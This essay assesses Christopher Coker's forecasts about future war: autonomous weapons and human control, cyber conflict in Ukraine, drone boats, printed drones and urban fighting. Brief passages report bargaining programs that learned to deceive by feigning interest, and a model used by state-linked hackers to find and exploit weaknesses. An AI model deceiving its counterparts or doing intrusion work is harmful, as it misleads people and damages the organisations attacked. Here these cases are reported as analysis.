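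Campaigners want to keep people in charge, a demand known as "meaningful human control". Coker explains it as having a manual override switch, and also as taking final responsibility and not leaving the choice of targets to a computer. But someone with an override switch and two seconds to use it may carry the responsibility without having made any real choice. Under Arkin's scheme, commanders exercise control mostly in advance, by defining the mission and setting the limits. Coker calls meaningful human control a contested idea because human control in war has so often led to atrocities. Bareis and Bächle add that people rarely demand such explicit oversight of other weapons that can do just as much harm, such as landmines.

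### War as "the human thing"

The larger question in Coker's 2018 essay is whether war will remain human. He starts from the Greek historian Thucydides, who called war "the human thing". He then turns to *Man, the State and War* (1959), in which the American scholar Kenneth Waltz looked for the causes of war at three levels, or "images": human nature, the state and the system of states. Coker thinks Waltz's picture of human nature is out of date, because in 1959 people assumed that only humans could play chess or fly a plane. He asks whether artificial intelligence should become a fourth image.

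Coker borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between competence and comprehension. A modern lift plans its own journeys to save time and energy, but it understands nothing about passengers or buildings. The ethical governor is another good example, though Coker doesn't use it this way. In a second test, the simulated drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery was on a list of protected cultural sites, not because it understood that anyone was in mourning. This was competent behaviour, but it would have failed if the soldiers had held the funeral in an unlisted field.

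Coker doesn't explain how artificial intelligence would cause a war, as a fourth image would have to. If a government builds robots because it fears its neighbour's robots, Waltz's existing levels cover the case. A better candidate is a war that nobody chose, in which an automated system mistakes an exercise for an attack and strikes first. Dennett's distinction makes this plausible, because the machine would need no ambitions or hatred. Coker instead follows the physicist Paul Davies into speculation about alien robots that have lost interest in the physical world and spend their time proving theorems. He suggests that our own killing machines may one day refuse to fight too, in which case there will be no fourth image.

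He found it more depressing to think that machines might copy us and conclude that war is what humans do. As a sign of this, he wrote that an algorithm on Facebook had learned to lie by watching its users. He was probably referring to a 2017 experiment in which Facebook's researchers trained programs to bargain. The programs learned to get better deals by feigning interest in things they didn't want and giving them up later. Nobody had programmed them to deceive, which supports his point reasonably well, although they weren't watching Facebook's users.

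### The forecasts in late 2026

In 2013 Coker bet that robots would be able to share their thoughts with us within 30 years, and possibly sooner. In 2018 he wrote that "the day that machines can think for themselves is a long way off". The two forecasts may still be compatible, since the bet runs until 2043, 25 years after the second forecast.

As of late 2026, AI systems hold long conversations, write working software, prove new mathematical theorems and set out their reasoning in ordinary language as they work. If thinking means doing intellectual work, the 2018 statement proved wrong within eight years, and Coker has won his bet in spirit before its deadline. If it means having conscious experiences, nobody can say whether these systems think, because, as Coker noted, we still don't know what consciousness is. The first meaning matters more for war, because a commander can use a good battle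 plan from a computer without knowing whether the computer was conscious.

Coker was also partly right about how machines would become intelligent. In 2013 he described neural networks that might develop intelligence as children do, by observing the world and being taught. Today's systems are neural networks, but they learned largely from text, whereas he expected intelligence to emerge from robots learning to walk. Artificial intelligence has advanced faster than robotics, and his remark about the slowness of robotics has proved more accurate than his remark about thinking machines.

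Weapons have changed less than the 2003 study predicted. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that in a few places armies have used drones that can strike targets independently, but that no widespread rollout has followed. Campaigners want rules before the weapons become too common to control, another example of the Collingridge dilemma.

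The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. In 2023 its members told a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries endorsed the draft as a basis for negotiations in September 2025, and more than 70 did a year later. The experts adopted a final text in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls it an incomplete record of their progress but a sufficient foundation for a treaty.

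Governments did not build on it as campaigners had hoped. Halfway through the review conference in November, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention works by consensus, so a single country can stop an agreement, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. ABC News reported on 21 November that the conference ended with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to make it binding.

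## Cyber conflict, cities and armed groups

Only governments can join a treaty on autonomous weapons, but Coker expected them to lose some of their control over war. The blog *Just Finished Reading* has the longest list of the kinds of war the book considers. In a "cool" war, rivals would use economic pressure, stolen secrets, political manipulation, sabotage and assassination. Companies might hire mercenaries to fight over markets and resources, or street gangs and drug cartels might fight paramilitary police in vast slums. The blogger phrases almost all of this as questions. The publisher does the same in its description of the book, and also asks whether war will become "smaller".

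The publisher's questions can't be checked as predictions, but it makes one firm statement, that this century is unlikely to be less bloody than the last. This century's wars have so far killed far fewer people than the two world wars did, but at the same point in the last century, in 1926, its deadliest war had not yet begun. Coker's own forecasts in the first chapter are easier to check because, according to the blogger, they generally extend no further than 2035. Just over half of that period has passed.

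| Idea | Source | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists and other irregular fighters will be more imaginative than states | Coker, chapter 1 | Forecast, hedged with "it may well be" |
| Drones will radically change the character of war, especially at sea | Coker, chapter 1 | Possibility ("might") |
| 3-D-printed drones will fly by 2040, and probably much earlier | Coker, chapter 1, citing BAE Systems | Dated forecast |
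| War will move into cyberspace and orbit | Publisher's description | Question |
| War will be more intense in poor, crowded cities | Publisher's description | Question |

### Cyber conflict and "unpeace"

In his 2023 essay, Coker borrowed the word "unpeace" from Lucas Kello, a scholar of cyber conflict. It means hostility that does more harm than states normally accept in peacetime but falls short of the physical violence of war. Coker's examples were Russia's troll factories, whose staff spread political messages online under false identities, and the 2007 cyber-attacks on Estonia.

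The Estonian attacks began after the government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. For about three weeks, attackers sent so much traffic to the websites of ministries, banks and newspapers that many of the sites stopped working. Nobody died, and the services recovered. Estonia blamed Russia, which denied responsibility, and an Estonian court eventually fined one student.

"Unpeace" describes this episode better than "war" does, because there was no violence. But the word creates a difficulty for Coker. He writes that the border between war and peace has become more porous, and he lists nine labels that scholars have invented for the results, including "hybrid", "grey zone" and "shadow" war. He compares war to a virus that produces variants, which fits his view that the character of war changes while its nature does not. However, the comparison only works if we can tell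 which acts are war. Otherwise we can't use them to test a claim about what all wars have in common.

The war in Ukraine is a better test of whether hacking can replace fighting. If it could, a government with skilled hackers should need fewer missiles and soldiers. Russia had such hackers, who knew Ukraine's networks well. In December 2015 they cut off electricity to about 230,000 people for up to six hours. About an hour before the invasion of February 2022, they disabled tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's satellite network, which the Ukrainian army used. In December 2023 an attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, cut off about 24 million customers, many of them for days.

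These were serious attacks, but none gave Russia a decisive advantage. In April 2022 Ukrainian defenders stopped malware that was meant to shut down electrical substations, and from that autumn Russia attacked the power grid mainly with missiles and drones. A missile can destroy a transformer that takes months to replace, whereas engineers restored power within hours after the 2015 hack. The public record may understate the value of hacking, however, because hackers who steal military plans try to leave no trace.

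People outside any army also took part. In July 2025 two groups of hackers, one from the Belarusian opposition, attacked the Russian airline Aeroflot, which cancelled dozens of flights. This modestly supports the idea that citizens can join a war between states on their own initiative.

More destructive attacks have usually needed a government. Yahyaoui adds his own example, Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme. He mentions it as a way to paralyse a rival's command system, which it did not do. He says that American and Israeli intelligence agencies designed it and that a third of the 45,000 systems it infected were outside Iran.

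Artificial intelligence could reduce the labour such work requires. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and did most of the other work, while people made only a handful of decisions. Small groups can also use similar tools, though defenders can use them to find and repair flaws first.

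### Satellites and a private company

The Viasat attack was the closest the invasion came to war in space at its outset, but the hackers disabled equipment on the ground. Viasat's satellite was far above low Earth orbit, which extends to about 2,000 kilometres. Russia had shown that it could destroy a satellite in low orbit when it blew up one of its own in November 2021, leaving more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. But neither side shot down the other's satellites in the first three years of the war.

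Space mattered more for what satellites let people do on Earth than as a place to fight. Ukraine came to depend on Starlink, a network of thousands of small satellites that belongs to the American company SpaceX. In 2022 the company's owner, Elon Musk, refused a Ukrainian request to switch on the service around Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to guide explosive boats towards the Russian fleet. A businessman's decision had affected a naval attack, which supports Coker's interest in companies more than the idea of battles in space.

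### Drones at sea

Coker based his remark about drones at sea on the X-47B, an experimental jet that had taken off from and landed on an American aircraft carrier. It never entered service, and in 2016 the US Navy chose to develop an unarmed refuelling drone instead. The major change in drone warfare at sea came from small, cheap drone boats packed with explosives.

Drones have changed where ships can safely go as well as how many get hit, as we would expect if they had radically changed naval war. Ukraine had almost no navy left in 2022, yet by the end of 2023 its missiles and drone boats had driven much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of its main base in Crimea. In May 2025 Ukraine said its drone boats had shot down two Russian fighter jets with missiles.

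In the summer of 2026 Ukraine attacked the ships carrying Russia's fuel. *The Last Thing a Russian Tanker Sees* (Bellini, 2026) reports that drones struck roughly 90 Russian vessels in the Sea of Azov in seven days, as part of an effort to cut off fuel to occupied Crimea. In *Ukrainian Drones Hit 20 Russian Vessels in Black Sea* (Pruchnicka, 2026), the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, Robert Brovdi, said that they had hit 20 vessels in a single night, 17 of them oil tankers. Brovdi had an interest in high numbers, and a "hit" can mean anything from a scorched deck to a sinking. Some of the drones may have been aircraft rather than boats, but boats did take part in the wider campaign. *Ukraine Hit Two Large Russia-Linked Oil Tankers in Black Sea* (gCaptain, 2026) attributes those two strikes to naval drones.

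Attacks also damaged merchant ships with no military purpose. MarineLink's *Oil Tanker Attacked by Drone in the Black Sea* (2026), a Reuters article, reports that two drones damaged the *Nordic Zenith* on 17 July near a Russian terminal that handles about 80% of Kazakhstan's oil exports. ExxonMobil had chartered the tanker, according to Reuters's sources. Thirteen of the crew left the ship and nine chose to stay. The terminal's operator did not say who was responsible. Reuters noted that both Russia and Ukraine had sharply increased their attacks on shipping, which it called a new phase of the war.

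The campaign then spread. Altman (2026) reports in *Ukrainian Sea Drones Strike Russian Black Sea Resort Town Of Sochi* that in September Ukrainian drone boats struck the port of Sochi for the first time. Two months later *Beyond the Black Sea*, published by the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reported five attacks in 12 days on vessels linked to the Russian military, in waters from the Baltic to the Mediterranean.

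Tankers were also attacked in the Iran–Iraq War of the 1980s and the recent war between the United States and Iran, but Korshak (2026), in *Ukraine Anti-Ship Drones Set Russian Shadow Fleet Tankers Afire At Furious Pace*, finds that Ukraine was hitting them faster than the attackers in either war. Drones increased the pace and let a country with hardly any warships carry out such a campaign. Coker was right about the character of naval war, though he offered the idea only as a possibility and had a different machine in mind. As for the publisher's question about "smaller" wars, this one involves two large armies and has disrupted the trade of countries that are not fighting in it.

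### Printed drones

Coker's forecast that 3-D-printed drones would fly before 2040 had already come true when he made it. Engineers at the University of Southampton flew a small drone with a printed airframe in 2011, and the Royal Navy launched one from a patrol ship in July 2015, two months before *Future War* came out. BAE Systems had imagined an aircraft that would print small drones on board during a mission, which is much harder, but Coker left out the onboard printing.

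BAE's version would be fulfilled if a crew could make the drones it needed during an operation. Navies are part of the way there. In August 2026, TechRadar's *3D-printed drones built on a US Navy ship for the first time* reported that the company Firestorm Labs had printed 12 drones on the USS *Essex* during a voyage in the Pacific. The US Army has also flown a drone with a printed engine. Griessel (2026), in *The US Army Just Flew A Drone With A 3D-Printed Engine*, says the main attraction is that units don't have to stock different parts everywhere they go.

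This is useful, but it isn't yet the "quantum leap" that Coker expected. Twelve drones are very few compared with the roughly two million that Ukrainian manufacturers made in 2024, and a ship that prints airframes still has to carry chips and batteries. Ordinary factories are still better for making most drones, and Coker himself quotes the computer scientist David Gelernter's rule that society replaces things when it finds something better, which may not be the newest.

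### Who invents new ways to fight

Coker ends his short history of air attack by suggesting that irregular fighters may be more imaginative than states. He thinks non-state actors entered that history very late, with the hijackings of the 1960s, and that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were the real "game changer". To check his suggestion, it helps to distinguish the first use of a method from its use on a large scale.

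Irregular fighters have often been the first to use new methods of attack. The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, hit a Saudi frigate with an explosive drone boat in January 2017, more than five years before Ukraine's first large raid with such boats. Around the time of the Houthi attack, Islamic State fighters in the Iraqi city of Mosul were dropping grenades from small commercial drones. Ukraine later used both methods on a scale neither group could match.

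But states can be just as inventive. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with 117 drones hidden in lorries that had been driven deep into the country. Coker associated this kind of surprise with terrorists. Ukraine and the Islamic State group have little in common except that both were fighting stronger enemies, so weakness may explain their inventiveness better than the lack of a government does. The Houthis also blur Coker's distinction, because they govern a capital city and receive weapons from Iran.

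### War in cities

More people live in cities than before, so more wars would reach cities even if armies chose their battlefields at random. In *Complex Terrain*, a collection on urban warfare, Jensen, Breitenbauch and Valeriano (2019) put the urban share of the world's population at 30% in 1950 and more than 55% in 2018. War is becoming more urban in a stronger sense only if fighting is moving into cities faster than people are, or if armed groups are seeking cities out.

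They have good reasons to do so. William Mullen, an American general who spent 19 months in and around Fallujah in Iraq, explains in the book's foreword that fighters there could disappear into the population and hide bombs in the rubbish on the streets. Buildings amplified the noise of their guns, so the Americans couldn't tell where the shots came from. Better equipment helped less than it would have in open country. According to another chapter, armies used to avoid cities or flatten them, but Western governments now expect their soldiers to protect the inhabitants.

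Sudan's war began in its capital, Khartoum. The Strategist's *When wars are fought in cities, nobody wins* (2023) reports an official count of 528 deaths after the first two weeks, when much of the fighting was in the city and water, food and electricity were running short. The army recaptured Khartoum in March 2025. That October its opponents, the Rapid Support Forces, took El Fasher in Darfur after besieging it for about 18 months. That same month, about 2,500 police raided two groups of slums in Rio de Janeiro, and more than 120 people died. The gang there used drones to drop explosives on the police, which is very close to one of the possibilities on the blogger's list.

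These cases show that urban fighting can be extremely destructive, but not that it is replacing other kinds. Much of the land war in Ukraine has taken place in fields and small towns, and the war's newest phase is at sea. The size of a city is also a poor guide to the danger. The list of the 20 largest cities in *Complex Terrain* includes Shanghai, Tokyo and Seoul but not Khartoum, El Fasher or Port-au-Prince. Michael Evans, who endorsed *Future War*, argues in *Future war in cities* (2016) that many cities are unique in their government, buildings and population, and that soldiers should work more closely with people who study cities. If he is right, a forecast about "the cities of the developing world" is too broad to be much use.

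Port-au-Prince, Haiti's capital, comes closest to the future that the publisher and the blogger describe. Small Wars Journal (2025) distinguishes a "feral" city, where order has collapsed, from one that a criminal group governs and fights for. It puts Port-au-Prince in the second category because a confederation of gangs is waging a "crime war" there. Since March 2025 the government has attacked the gangs with explosive drones. It has also hired a company owned by Erik Prince, the founder of the private military firm Blackwater.

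Haiti is a less clear case of a government losing its monopoly on force, because its government may not have had one. According to Jensen and colleagues, heavily armed gangs already controlled the streets and slums of Port-au-Prince in 2006, when UN troops fought them in increasingly large operations. The gangs kept local support through fear and by providing services that people couldn't get from the government.
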